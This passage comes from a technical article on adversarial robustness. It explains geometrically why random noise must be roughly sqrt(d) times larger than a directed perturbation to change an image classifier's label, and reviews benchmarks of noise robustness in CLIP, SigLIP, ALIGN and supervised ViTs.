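Searching for the lowest strength that changes the label takes queries, so it measures the model's weakness and not what a blind attacker would achieve with one upload. With random noise, the result also depends on the number of draws and on whether the search scales up one fixed pattern or draws a new one at each step. If only one noise pattern in 100 changes the label at some low σ, a single try will almost certainly fail, but 100 fresh tries have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a search that keeps redrawing the noise will eventually accept that σ as sufficient. Images whose label never changes must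 stay in the calculation, because a median over the successes alone makes the corruption look more effective than it is.

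## Theory: why random noise must be larger than a directed perturbation

The three equal-sized corruptions in the previous section each moved the image an L2 distance of about 43. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used PGD to attack a photo of a panda and found an error at an L2 distance of only 0.19. Most of this gap comes from the number of dimensions. A 224×224 RGB image is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, where a random direction is almost at right angles to any given direction, including the one that leads to the nearest error.

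### The shortest step to a flat boundary

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ for an image $x$, where $w$ has one weight per pixel value. It labels the image a dog if the score is positive and a wolf if it is negative. The boundary between the classes is the flat surface on which $f(x) = 0$.

A change $\delta$ to a picture of a dog alters the score by $w \cdot \delta$, so it reaches the boundary when $w \cdot \delta = -f(x)$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, which gives a minimum length for $\delta$:

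$$\|\delta\| \ \ge\ r = \frac{f(x)}{\|w\|}$$

The change $-r\,w/\|w\|$ has this length and reaches the boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can compute it directly, because $w$ is the gradient of the score.

CLIP's boundary between dog and wolf consists of the images whose embeddings are equally similar to both sentences. This boundary is flat in embedding space but generally curved in pixel space, because the image encoder is nonlinear. In pixel space, the gradient of the difference between the two similarities therefore takes the place of $w$.

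### How much of a random step is useful

Let $n$ be the direction of the shortest step and $u$ a random direction, both unit vectors. The squares of $u$'s $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, $1/d$. This is still true if we rotate the axes so that one lies along $n$, so the component of $u$ along $n$ typically has size $1/\sqrt{d}$.

For $d = 150{,}528$, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. A random change moves the image towards or away from the boundary by about 1/388 of the change's length, and the rest of the movement is parallel to the boundary. To cover the distance $r$, the change has to be about $388r$ long.

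If the weights in $w$ are normally distributed, about 80% of an FGSM step's length lies along $n$. With ε = 4/255, the step is 6.1 long and moves the image 4.9 towards the boundary. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.38, the highest severity level in ImageNet-C, is about 147 long before clipping but typically moves the image only 0.38 towards or away from the boundary.

The factor √d is a typical value, and individual draws vary widely. In high dimensions the component along $n$ is close to normally distributed, which gives the chance that a single draw crosses a flat boundary:

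| Noise length, as a multiple of $r\sqrt{d}$ | Draws that change the label |
|---|---|
| 0.43 | 1% |
| 0.78 | 10% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 4 | 40% |
| Any length | under 50% |

With two classes and a flat boundary, half of all random directions lead away from the boundary, so noise in those directions fails at any strength. More classes help the attacker. If ten wrong classes had flat boundaries at distance $r$ in perpendicular directions, random noise of length $r\sqrt{d}$ would cross at least one of them 82% of the time.

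Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the √d rule for linear classifiers, up to constants that depend on the chosen error rate. They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. The average distance to the boundary was 0.08, and random noise could reach a length of 0.97, about 12 times that distance, before it changed more than 1% of the labels. The images have 784 pixels, so the ratio predicted by the first row of the table is also about 12 ($0.43 \times \sqrt{784}$).

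### Optimising within a random subspace

An attacker might be able to combine $m$ random patterns and choose how much of each to use. The possible combinations form a random $m$-dimensional subspace. By the same averaging argument, the projection of $n$ onto this subspace has a squared length of about $m/d$. The best combination points along that projection, so the attacker needs a change of about $r\sqrt{d/m}$.

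Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this in *Robustness of classifiers* for linear classifiers with any number of classes. They call the setting semi-random, and a single random direction is the case $m = 1$. The required length is inversely proportional to the square root of the subspace dimension $m$, so using 1% of the dimensions reduces it from $388r$ to $10r$.

Choosing the best combination of random patterns is much more effective than trying them one at a time. The best of 1,000 random directions has a component along $n$ of about $3.2/\sqrt{d}$, so it needs a length of about $120r$. The best combination of the same 1,000 patterns needs only about $12r$, but finding it requires gradients or many queries, so a blind attacker is limited to one random pattern ($m = 1$). Searches over the settings of computer-generated textures such as Perlin and Gabor noise use a related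 idea, but their patterns are far from random.

The theorem is also least precise at $m = 1$. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, it guarantees with 90% probability that a perturbation in a random direction must be at least 74 times the shortest length. The upper limit is about 33,000 times √d, which is too loose to be useful. Fawzi and colleagues note that a wide range is unavoidable for a single random direction, because some are almost parallel to the boundary.

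For larger subspaces, the prediction is accurate even on nonlinear networks. Fawzi and colleagues tested four combinations of network and dataset, including two networks trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. As $m$ fell from $d/4$ to $d/100$, the measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. But on ImageNet, $d/100$ is still about 1,500 dimensions, so these results do not test the prediction for a single random direction.

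### Curved boundaries

Extending these results to neural networks requires an assumption about how much the boundary curves. A random change moves about $r\sqrt{d}$ parallel to the boundary, far enough for even slight curvature to matter. Over that distance, a boundary with curvature $\kappa$ departs from its tangent plane by about $\kappa r^2 d/2$. The flat calculation holds only if this departure is small compared with $r$, which requires $\kappa r$ to be well below $2/d$.

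Fawzi and colleagues make the condition precise by fitting balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, on whichever side has less room. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. Their theorem for nonlinear classifiers covers smooth boundaries that satisfy

$$\kappa\, r \ \le\ \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d}$$

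Here $r$ is the distance to the boundary in question and $\zeta_2$ is a constant close to 1 for large $m$. If the condition holds for every wrong class whose boundary is near the image, the √(d/m) rule holds up to constants with high probability.

This condition is extremely strict for a single random direction. Even with $\zeta_2 = 1$, the radius of curvature would have to be at least 750,000 times the distance to the boundary, and at a typical confidence setting $\zeta_2$ makes the condition about 1,000 times stricter. The theorem holds for any classifier that meets the condition, but this is hard to check for a large network. Fawzi and colleagues instead plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat except at corners where several classes meet. The curvature they estimated from one of these slices was low enough to meet the condition for subspaces of about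 $d/1000$ dimensions, or about 150 for a 224-pixel image.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses a weaker assumption that also allows for kinks. Near the image, the boundary only has to lie between two parallel planes. If each plane is at most $\gamma r$ from the boundary point nearest the image, the lower bound is multiplied by $1-\gamma$ and the upper bound by $1+\gamma$. The boundary must, with high probability, stay between the planes out to the full length of the noise.

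They then tested single random draws of noise on VGG-19, a standard image network, using 200 ImageNet images. Their formula has one free constant, which they had fitted on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. With the same constant, the formula accurately predicted how much noise it took to change 1.5% of VGG-19's labels. This is better evidence for the √d rule at $m = 1$ than the curvature theorem, but it comes from only one network.

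More recent measurements suggest that boundaries are flatter in random directions than in the directions an attacker would choose. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. For each of 100 images, they searched for the direction to the nearest boundary, then for the nearest boundary in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The boundaries curved notably more within the subspaces spanned by these adversarial directions than within random subspaces.

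The boundary was also close in many directions. On a normally trained network, a change of length 0.25 altered the label of 98 of the 100 images in the first direction and 89 in the tenth. If there were only a single flat boundary, moving in the second direction would never reach it, because any direction at right angles to $n$ runs parallel to the boundary. A real image must therefore have several boundaries, curved boundaries or both nearby, so random noise can cause an error in more ways than the distance to the nearest boundary implies.

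### Estimating the distance from errors in noise

Ford and colleagues turned the argument around and used the error rate under Gaussian noise to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Adding noise of standard deviation σ moves the image along $n$ by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation σ. The noisy image crosses a flat boundary when this amount exceeds $r$, so the error rate is $\mu = 1 - \Phi(r/\sigma)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Solving for the distance gives

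$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the noisy versions of an image at σ = 0.1. Only 1% of normal draws exceed 2.33 standard deviations, so the boundary is at a distance of $2.33 \times 0.1$, or 0.23. A typical noise vector has length $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is 38.8 for a 224 × 224 RGB image, or 167 times that distance.

The formula contains σ but not $d$, which makes it easy to apply. For an image 0.25 from a single flat boundary, it predicts these error rates at three of ImageNet-C's strengths for Gaussian noise:

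| Severity level | σ | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 26% |

Clipping makes the strongest noise somewhat weaker than it is in the formula. Even so, the table shows how noise can be hundreds of times less efficient than a directed change and still cause many errors. The attacker compensates with a much larger change, limited only by whether people can still recognise the picture.

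For neural networks the formula is an approximation. Ford and colleagues tested it on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image they found the σ that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. PGD can miss closer errors, so the distances it finds are upper limits on the true distances.

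The panda photo is an example of such a miss. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", and from that rate the formula predicts a boundary at a distance of 0.246. A PGD attack aimed at that class found an error fairly close to the prediction, at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found a different wrong class, "indri", at only 0.024. The error rate for one class helps estimate the distance to the boundary with that class, but the boundary with another class may be much closer.

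The formula can also fail badly, since resistance to small directed changes does not guarantee resistance to noise. Ford and colleagues examined a handwriting classifier that adversarial training (training on attacked images) had made resistant to small L∞ changes, apparently because it had learned to threshold the pixel values. Under noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. When noise turned 20% of the pixels black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary classifier.

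### A bound for noisy images

Another result in the same paper holds for every classifier, however curved its boundaries are. It comes from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about sets of points and random noise. If the error rate under Gaussian noise is μ, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

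The expression is the same as before, but it now bounds the distance from a typical noisy image to the nearest error, rather than estimating the distance from the clean image. At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the error region.

The clean image can be much further from an error than a typical noisy image is. For example, a classifier might be right about every version of a picture within a distance of 38.96 from the clean image and wrong about every version beyond it. The lengths of noise vectors at σ = 0.1 cluster tightly around 38.8, and about 1% exceed 38.96. A typical noisy image is then only 0.16 from an error, well within the bound, although the clean image is 38.96 away. The flat-boundary formula would put the nearest error only 0.23 from the clean image.

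Real networks seem to behave much as they would if their error boundaries were flat. Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error for five models by drawing 1,000 noisy versions of each test image and running PGD on every one. The distances were close to the theoretical maximum, which only a flat boundary attains. Because the inequality limits this distance for a given error rate, keeping noisy images far from any error requires extremely low error rates under noise.

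None of this explains why errors are so close to clean images. Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied this question in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, using synthetic drawings for which they could compute every correct label. They trained a network on 66 million drawings to tell whether a curve crosses itself. PGD with an L2 budget of 0.15 reduced its accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. When they restricted the attack to changes that produced another valid drawing, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. Most of the nearby errors were outside the training distribution.

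Training with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08 raised accuracy under the same PGD attack to 92.84%. PGD remained much more effective than Gaussian noise of equal length, and Kindermans and Staats think the isoperimetric inequality explains only part of that difference. They also expect noise training to work less well on data like ImageNet, which has far fewer images and less reliable labels.

### Salt-and-pepper noise

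When a mid-grey image lies near a flat decision boundary, each black or white dot of salt-and-pepper noise raises or lowers the classifier's score at random. If the classifier's weights are spread over many pixels, the total change is close to normally distributed, so salt-and-pepper noise should cause about the same error rate as Gaussian noise of equal L2 length.

When all three colour values of a pixel turn black or white together rather than independently, the typical change in the classifier's score is √3 times as large if the classifier responds only to brightness, and zero if it responds only to differences between the colours.

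How much larger random noise must be than a directed attack depends on the norm. Franceschi and colleagues model sparse noise as random changes with a limited L1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes. The best attack under this norm puts the whole change on the single most sensitive value. For a typical linear classifier, random noise must then be about $\sqrt{2d \ln d}$, or 1,900, times as large as the directed attack, up to constants.

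Salt-and-pepper noise on an ordinary photo also has a non-random part. Averaged over many draws, the noisy image is $(1-p)x + p/2$, the same as the photo under a grey overlay with opacity $p$. At ImageNet-C's highest severity, where $p = 0.27$, the noise amounts to a 27% grey overlay plus random variation around it. The √d rule applies only to the random variation.

### Overlays

An overlay of a texture $t$ changes the image by $\alpha(t-x)$. With a flat boundary, the label flips when the part of this change along $n$ reaches $r$:

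$$\alpha\,(t-x)\cdot n \ \ge\ r$$

If $(t-x)\cdot n$ is negative, the overlay moves the image away from the boundary and no opacity will flip the label. If it is positive, the required length is $r$ divided by the cosine of the angle between the overlay and the shortest path to the boundary. For a random direction, that cosine is about 1/388, so the required length is about $388r$.

A small departure from randomness is enough to matter. The overlay in the equal-size example had a length of 43.4, so it needs a cosine of 0.0058 to cross a boundary 0.25 away. That is about 2.2 times the typical value for a random direction, and only about 1.3% of random directions reach it. A texture full of edges or repeated shapes could easily have a larger cosine, since image classifiers respond to such features, but it could also have a smaller one.

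For random textures, Franceschi and colleagues proved a more general version of the √d rule. They allow Gaussian noise in which neighbouring pixels vary together, as described by a covariance matrix Σ, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. For a linear classifier, the ratio of the random length to the shortest length is, up to constants,

$$\frac{\|w\|}{\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|}$$

Independent noise must be larger than a directed perturbation by a factor of √d. The same factor applies to smooth or patterned noise if the classifier's weights have no particular relation to the pattern. Structure therefore helps the attacker only when it concentrates the noise in directions to which the classifier is unusually sensitive.

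Suppose a random texture varies equally in 1% of the dimensions, and these dimensions contain half of the squared length of $w$. The factor drops from 388 to 55, so the texture can be one-seventh as long as independent noise. If the dimensions contain only 1% of the squared length, as they would by chance, the factor remains 388.

Franceschi and colleagues tested structured noise by adding it only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 ImageNet images. They expected VGG-19 to tolerate noise of length between half and twice $r\sqrt{d}$. The results roughly agreed, but images with many white pixels often tolerated more than predicted. The researchers suggest this is because white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise is not random with respect to the classifier's boundary.

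In an example that points the other way, Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", then searched it for the smallest combination that fooled a network. With this combination added, the photo looked the same, but the network labelled it a pineapple. They note that this goes beyond their theory, because the subspace wasn't random. Finding the combination also required optimising against the network, so the example shows that harmful combinations of words exist, not that a blind attacker would find one.

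Ford and colleagues' formula is harder to use with overlays. For a random texture, σ must be the standard deviation of the noise along $n$, which nobody can work out without knowing the model. Using the per-pixel σ instead could give a distance that is several times too small or too large. The isoperimetric bound still holds in a weaker form if σ is replaced by the standard deviation in the texture's most variable direction. A fixed texture at a fixed opacity either changes an image's label or doesn't, so it has no error rate on that image to use in either expression.

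### Contrastive models

The isoperimetric bound applies to CLIP without further assumptions, but the √d rule and the distance formula depend on how flat CLIP's decision boundaries are. The experiments described so far used conventional classifiers with a fixed list of classes, so they don't show how flat CLIP's boundaries are.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, added uniform random noise to images and measured how far CLIP's embedding moved relative to its length. At noise amplitudes of 1/255 and 4/255, the embeddings of images already altered by PGD moved much less than those of clean images. With stronger noise, the movement of the attacked images' embeddings rose disproportionately.

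If CLIP's encoder were close to linear over the distance a PGD attack moves an image, the same noise would move the embedding by similar amounts before and after the attack. The measurements suggest that the encoder's sensitivity to noise changes considerably over that distance. They don't show whether the decision boundaries are curved, because an embedding can move farther without getting closer to a wrong class. A direct test would measure the σ at which CLIP mislabels 1% of an image's noisy versions and compare it with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient attack can find.

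## Benchmark tests: how noise lowers accuracy and which model designs suffer most

In theory, a model's error rate under noise is related to the distance to the nearest decision boundary, but only if the boundary is nearly flat. Benchmark tests don't depend on that assumption. Researchers add noise of a known strength to thousands of labelled images and count how many the model still classifies correctly.

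### Accuracy at the highest severity

Most of these tests use CLIP models whose image encoder is a vision transformer, or ViT. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a vector and processes the vectors together. ViT-B/16 is a base-sized ViT with 16×16-pixel patches, and ViT-L/14 is a larger one with 14×14-pixel patches.

*BATCLIP* (Maharana, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) tested zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. The two CIFAR datasets apply the same corruptions as ImageNet-C to 32×32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes. *Uniformity First* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami, 2025) tested an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. Its results include shot noise, which imitates random variation in the amount of light reaching a sensor and is therefore stronger in bright areas.

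All the noise in this table is at severity level 5:

| Model | Classes | Noise | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 10 (CIFAR) | Gaussian | 90.1% | 37.92% | 58% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 100 (CIFAR) | Gaussian | 46.1% or 49% | 10.79% | 77% or 78% |
| LAION ViT-B/16 | 1,000 (ImageNet) | Gaussian | 66.97% | 6.02% | 91% |
| LAION ViT-B/16 | 1,000 (ImageNet) | Impulse | 66.97% | 6.12% | 91% |
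| LAION ViT-B/16 | 1,000 (ImageNet) | Shot | 66.97% | 7.88% | 88% |

Maharana and colleagues give both clean figures for the ResNet-101. The relative fall in accuracy understates the attack success rate, so Gaussian noise at level 5 (σ = 0.38) changes at least nine in ten of the LAION model's correct answers on ImageNet, without any queries. Not all of these errors would count as successful attacks, since noise this strong often obscures the object.

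The CIFAR results come from much weaker noise (σ = 0.10), though resizing the images for CLIP enlarges the grain. The number of classes also affects accuracy, because random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet.

Averages over all 15 corruption types understate how much noise lowers accuracy. On ImageNet-C at level 5, the LAION model averaged 23.06%, nearly four times its accuracy under Gaussian noise. Its accuracy under brightness changes was 54.75%. Maharana and colleagues found a similar average for CLIP's ViT-B/16, 24.51%, compared with 67.7% on clean images. On CIFAR-100-C, the same model averaged 35.79%, down from 66.6%.

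### Lower severities

Maharana and colleagues found that accuracy dropped noticeably at severity level 1 for most corruption types. *SwordBench* reports a milder effect for a CLIP ViT-L/14, with accuracy loss becoming visible at level 3 for Gaussian noise (σ = 0.18) and at level 4 for shot noise.

The two tests differ in method as well as model size. *SwordBench* trains a small classifier on CLIP's embeddings to separate ten classes, including goldfish, pizza and tractor, rather than comparing images with sentences. Classes this different are probably far apart in the embedding space, so it takes more noise to make the classifier confuse them. A service that sorts photos into a few broad categories should therefore withstand more noise than one that names dog breeds.

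*SwordBench* also tested SigLIP 2, a newer version of SigLIP, and DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions. Of its 19 corruption types, only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across models. That makes them a good choice for an attacker who doesn't know which model a service uses.

### Prompts that name the corruption

A corruption changes only the image embedding, so one possible defence is to rewrite the class sentences. Adachi and colleagues tried the prompt "a photo of a [class name] corrupted by [corruption name]". They had GPT-4o write ten synonyms for each corruption name and combined the resulting prompts.

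| Prompt | Clean | Gaussian | Impulse | Shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a [class name]" | 66.97% | 6.02% | 6.12% | 7.88% |
| 80 general templates combined | 67.59% | 6.36% | 6.54% | 8.27% |
| Prompts naming the corruption | not applicable | 6.02% | 6.10% | 7.80% |

Naming the corruption did not help, probably because adding the same phrase to every class sentence moves all the text embeddings in a similar direction. The similarities may then rise or fall together, but the label depends on the differences between them.

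The model was also poor at recognising noise. When Adachi and colleagues had it choose among the 15 corruption names, it identified Gaussian noise 30.28% of the time, shot noise 0.70% and impulse noise 0.23%. Random guessing would score 6.7%. Better recognition might not have helped, though. The model identified fog 78.95% of the time, yet naming the fog lowered its accuracy on foggy images from 34.39% to 33.43%.

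*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) used an automatic search to find better prompts. This raised the clean ImageNet accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 from 66.94% to 69.51%, but made little difference on ImageNet-C across the models tested. Maharana and colleagues also found no drastic change when they tried other relevant templates with four image encoders.

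### Noise in specific domains

In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) chose corruptions to suit six practical domains. They gave GPT-4o a description of each domain and a list of corruptions that included Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise, and kept those it picked in most of ten runs. They then tested CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, a contrastive model from Google with a convolutional image encoder.

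The table gives clean accuracy, averaged over classes, then the mean corruption error (mCE) and the relative mCE, which measures only the accuracy lost to corruption. Both errors are ratios to those of CLIP ViT-L/14, which replaces AlexNet as the reference model and so scores 1.00 on each.

| Domain | CLIP, clean | SigLIP: clean; mCE; relative | ALIGN: clean; mCE; relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 74% | 80%; 1.09; 5.94 | 86%; 1.05; 10.39 |
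| Food photos | 86% | 53%; 2.21; 1.20 | 65%; 1.92; 1.59 |
| Manufacturing | 80% | 71%; 1.16; 0.82 | 80%; 1.16; 1.56 |
| Medical scan type | 97% | 59%; 3.42; 0.99 | 71%; 2.64; 1.03 |
| Facial expressions | 60% | 58%; 1.14; 2.58 | 65%; 1.20; 14.78 |
| Satellite images | 85% | 76%; 1.77; 14.24 | 75%; 1.75; 13.27 |

CLIP has the lowest mCE in every domain, but not always because it resists corruption better. On medical scans, SigLIP has an mCE of 3.42 but a relative score of 0.99, so it lost about as much accuracy as CLIP did. It made more errors mainly because it was already much worse on clean scans.

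On facial expressions, ALIGN's relative score of 14.78 looks far worse than its mCE of 1.20 because the relative score divides ALIGN's accuracy loss by CLIP's, which was tiny. If a single corruption had produced both of ALIGN's scores, CLIP would have lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy and ALIGN about 14.

These ratios average over all the corruptions in a domain, so they don't isolate the effect of salt-and-pepper noise, but the plots for facial expressions show it separately. Even a little noise brought ALIGN close to random guessing, although it had the highest accuracy of the three models on clean images. CLIP and SigLIP were more robust. Model size confounds the comparison, because the CLIP model was a ViT-L/14 and the SigLIP model a smaller ViT-B/16.

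Koddenbrock and colleagues also compared CLIP models with different image encoders. The two ResNets had mCEs of 1.25 to 1.65 relative to the ViT-L/14 in five domains, though one did better than the ViT-L/14 in manufacturing. Neither the ViT-B/16 nor the ViT-B/32 consistently outperformed the other.

A ViT-L/14 with the QuickGELU activation function had a lower mCE than the version without it in five of the six domains. This may be an artefact, because OpenAI trained CLIP with QuickGELU and the other version probably runs the same weights with an activation function they weren't trained with.

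### Are contrastive models weaker than supervised ones?

Wang and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with supervised networks of the same architecture, trained on labelled examples of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. CLIP was less accurate on ImageNet-C, averaged over all 15 corruptions and five severities. Across their synthetic shifts and adversarial attacks combined, it trailed by an average of 11.8%. However, contrastive models had the lowest average attack success rate in Zimmerli and colleagues' 2025 comparison of 36 models.

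The choice of metric could explain much of this. CLIP was already well behind on clean images:

| Architecture | Supervised, clean | Zero-shot CLIP, clean |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 59.85% |
| ResNet-101 | 76.20% | 62.32% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.73% | 63.40% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.20% | 66.94% |

If noise made both ViT-B/16 models lose 30% of their correct answers, accuracy would drop to 58.9% for the supervised model and 46.9% for CLIP. CLIP would be 12 points behind even though the noise did the same proportional damage to both. The attack success rate would be 30% for both models, which removes the effect of CLIP's lower accuracy on clean images.

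Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They define relative robustness as one model's accuracy on the altered images minus the other's, and CLIP does worse by this measure. Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy with the accuracy predicted from its clean accuracy by the general trend among ImageNet models. Outside the natural shifts, they call CLIP's effective robustness comparable to that of the standard models.

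A different metric can close the gap, but it can't put contrastive models ahead unless they really lose a smaller share of their correct answers. Model size is one possible reason why they might. Kim and colleagues measured the ImageNet accuracy of 1,174 pretrained models from the timm library before and after adding Gaussian noise, with σ between 0.10 and 0.22. Four supervised ViTs with the same patch size, resolution and training recipe show how much size matters:

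| Size | Clean | Noisy | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 75.46% | 40.34% | 47% |
| Small | 81.39% | 62.43% | 23% |
| Base | 84.53% | 71.19% | 16% |
| Large | 85.84% | 76.62% | 11% |

A comparison across many models can therefore favour the family with more large models. Wang and colleagues tested no CLIP transformer larger than base size.

Measured robustness also depends on the mix of corruptions tested. At level 5, the LAION model lost 91% of its accuracy under Gaussian noise and 18% under brightness changes. A study with few noise tests could make the same model look fairly robust.

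The 1,174 models include eight ViT-B/16 networks with a resolution of 224 pixels, so supervised and CLIP models can be compared at equal size. Four are supervised models, and the other four were first trained as CLIP models and then trained with supervision on ImageNet, so none of these four is zero-shot. ImageNet-1K is the usual 1,000-class dataset, and ImageNet-12K and 21K are larger versions.

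| Training | Clean | Noisy | Relative fall | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, AugReg recipe, 1K only | 79.15% | 62.21% | 21% | −375 |
| Supervised, AugReg2 recipe, 21K | 85.10% | 74.50% | 12% | −107 |
| Supervised, original recipe, 21K | 81.79% | 60.91% | 26% | −90 |
| Supervised, AugReg recipe, 21K | 84.53% | 71.19% | 16% | −65 |
| CLIP (OpenAI), then 12K | 85.94% | 70.81% | 18% | +74 |
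| CLIP (LAION), then 12K | 86.17% | 71.24% | 17% | +75 |
| CLIP (LAION), then 1K | 85.47% | 67.88% | 21% | +143 |
| CLIP (OpenAI), then 1K | 85.29% | 67.06% | 21% | +158 |

The average relative drop in accuracy is practically the same for the supervised models (18.8%) and the CLIP models (19.2%). CLIP does look weaker than the two supervised models with clean accuracy near 85%, which dropped by 12% and 16%. But the spread among supervised training recipes is larger than the gap between the two families.

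The metric therefore seems to explain most of CLIP's deficit in the 2024 study. Model size and the mix of corruptions may explain CLIP's lead in the 2025 study. Settling the question would require comparing zero-shot CLIP models with supervised models of equal size on noise alone, using attack success rate as the metric.

### Ranking 1,174 models

Kim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CLIP training makes ViTs vulnerable. They rank all 1,174 models by clean accuracy and again by noisy accuracy, and measure robustness by the change in rank. A model that moves from 862nd to 487th place scores −375, and a more negative score is better. They find that, by this measure, models resist noise better with larger patches, lower resolution, average pooling, and supervised rather than CLIP training.

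They justify the measure with a simple model of how accuracy declines. If model $i$ has clean accuracy $p_i$ and loses accuracy at a steady rate $\rho_i$ as the noise strength $\tau$ grows, its accuracy is $p_i - \rho_i\tau$. It draws level with model $j$ at

$$\tau^* = \frac{p_i - p_j}{\rho_i - \rho_j}$$

A model that declines slowly will overtake others as the noise gets stronger, and the change in rank counts these overtakings.

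The number of places a model gains or loses also depends on its starting rank. A model in 862nd place can rise up to 861 places, while one in 114th can rise only 113. In the table above, the AugReg model trained only on ImageNet-1K and the last CLIP model both lost 21% of their accuracy. The AugReg model rose 375 places and the CLIP model fell 158, even though the CLIP model was still almost five points more accurate under noise. Kim and colleagues try to avoid such problems by comparing models that differ in one design choice, but that choice often changes clean accuracy too.

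### Patch size

The patch-size result largely disappears when one looks at accuracy instead of rank. These supervised ViTs all take 224-pixel images:

| Model | Patch 16: clean; noisy; rank change | Patch 32: clean; noisy; rank change |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 21K | 81.39%; 62.43%; −165 | 76.00%; 57.14%; −443 |
| Base, 1K | 79.15%; 62.21%; −375 | 74.90%; 58.44%; −506 |
| Base, 21K | 84.53%; 71.19%; −65 | 80.71%; 65.31%; −327 |

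Kim and colleagues' main results include seven pairs of models with different patch sizes. In all seven, the model with larger patches was less accurate under noise, and in six it also lost a larger share of its clean accuracy. An attacker would do at least as well against the models that the study recommends.

The theory behind the recommendation is sound for an averaging filter. The first layer of an image network, called the stem, applies small grids of weights called kernels to the pixels. A kernel that averages $k \times k$ pixels reduces noise variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/k^2$, just as shrinking an image by a factor of $k$ does. Doubling $k$ from 16 to 32 cuts the remaining variance to a quarter. Kim and colleagues' proof for smoothing filters also covers such kernels.

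However, a ViT's patch layer contains hundreds of learned filters, and not all of them average pixels. A filter that responds to edges or fine texture has both positive and negative weights, and larger patches do not necessarily make it less sensitive to noise. Averaging over a larger area also removes detail that helps identify the object, which may be why the models with 32-pixel patches have lower clean accuracy.

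Kim and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks with the same recipe on five datasets, changing only the kernel size or the resolution. Larger kernels improved accuracy under noise in these tests, so they may help convolutional networks even though the ViT comparisons don't show a benefit.

### Resolution

The resolution result holds up better. In all ten pairs of supervised ViTs that differ only in taking 224-pixel or 384-pixel images, the 384-pixel model lost a larger share of its accuracy:

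| Model, patch 16 | 224 pixels: clean; noisy | 384 pixels: clean; noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny, AugReg, 21K | 75.46%; 40.34% | 78.42%; 30.50% |
| Base, original recipe, 21K | 81.79%; 60.91% | 84.20%; 54.91% |
| Base, AugReg, 21K | 84.53%; 71.19% | 85.99%; 70.89% |
| Large, AugReg, 21K | 85.84%; 76.62% | 87.08%; 76.23% |

Shrinking a noisy image further averages out more of the noise. In the larger models, the extra detail at 384 pixels almost made up for the extra noise.

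In tests by Koddenbrock and colleagues, CLIP's ViT-L/14 had a lower mCE at 336 pixels than at 224 in all six domains, although one sentence in the paper states the reverse. Part of that advantage came from better clean accuracy, and on the relative score the higher resolution was better in three domains and worse in three. The corruptions also included rotation and blur, so the result doesn't rule out a disadvantage for the higher resolution under noise.

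### Pooling

Pooling layers shrink a network's internal image by replacing each small window of values with one number. Max pooling keeps the largest value and average pooling keeps the mean. Kim and colleagues changed the pooling in the stem of ResNet-50-D, a common ResNet-50 variant, and trained it on five datasets:

| Dataset | Max pooling: clean; noisy | Average pooling: clean; noisy |
|---|---|---|
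| Pets | 85.3%; 47.8% | 84.8%; 53.6% |
| Caltech-101 objects | 80.5%; 59.8% | 81.6%; 61.6% |
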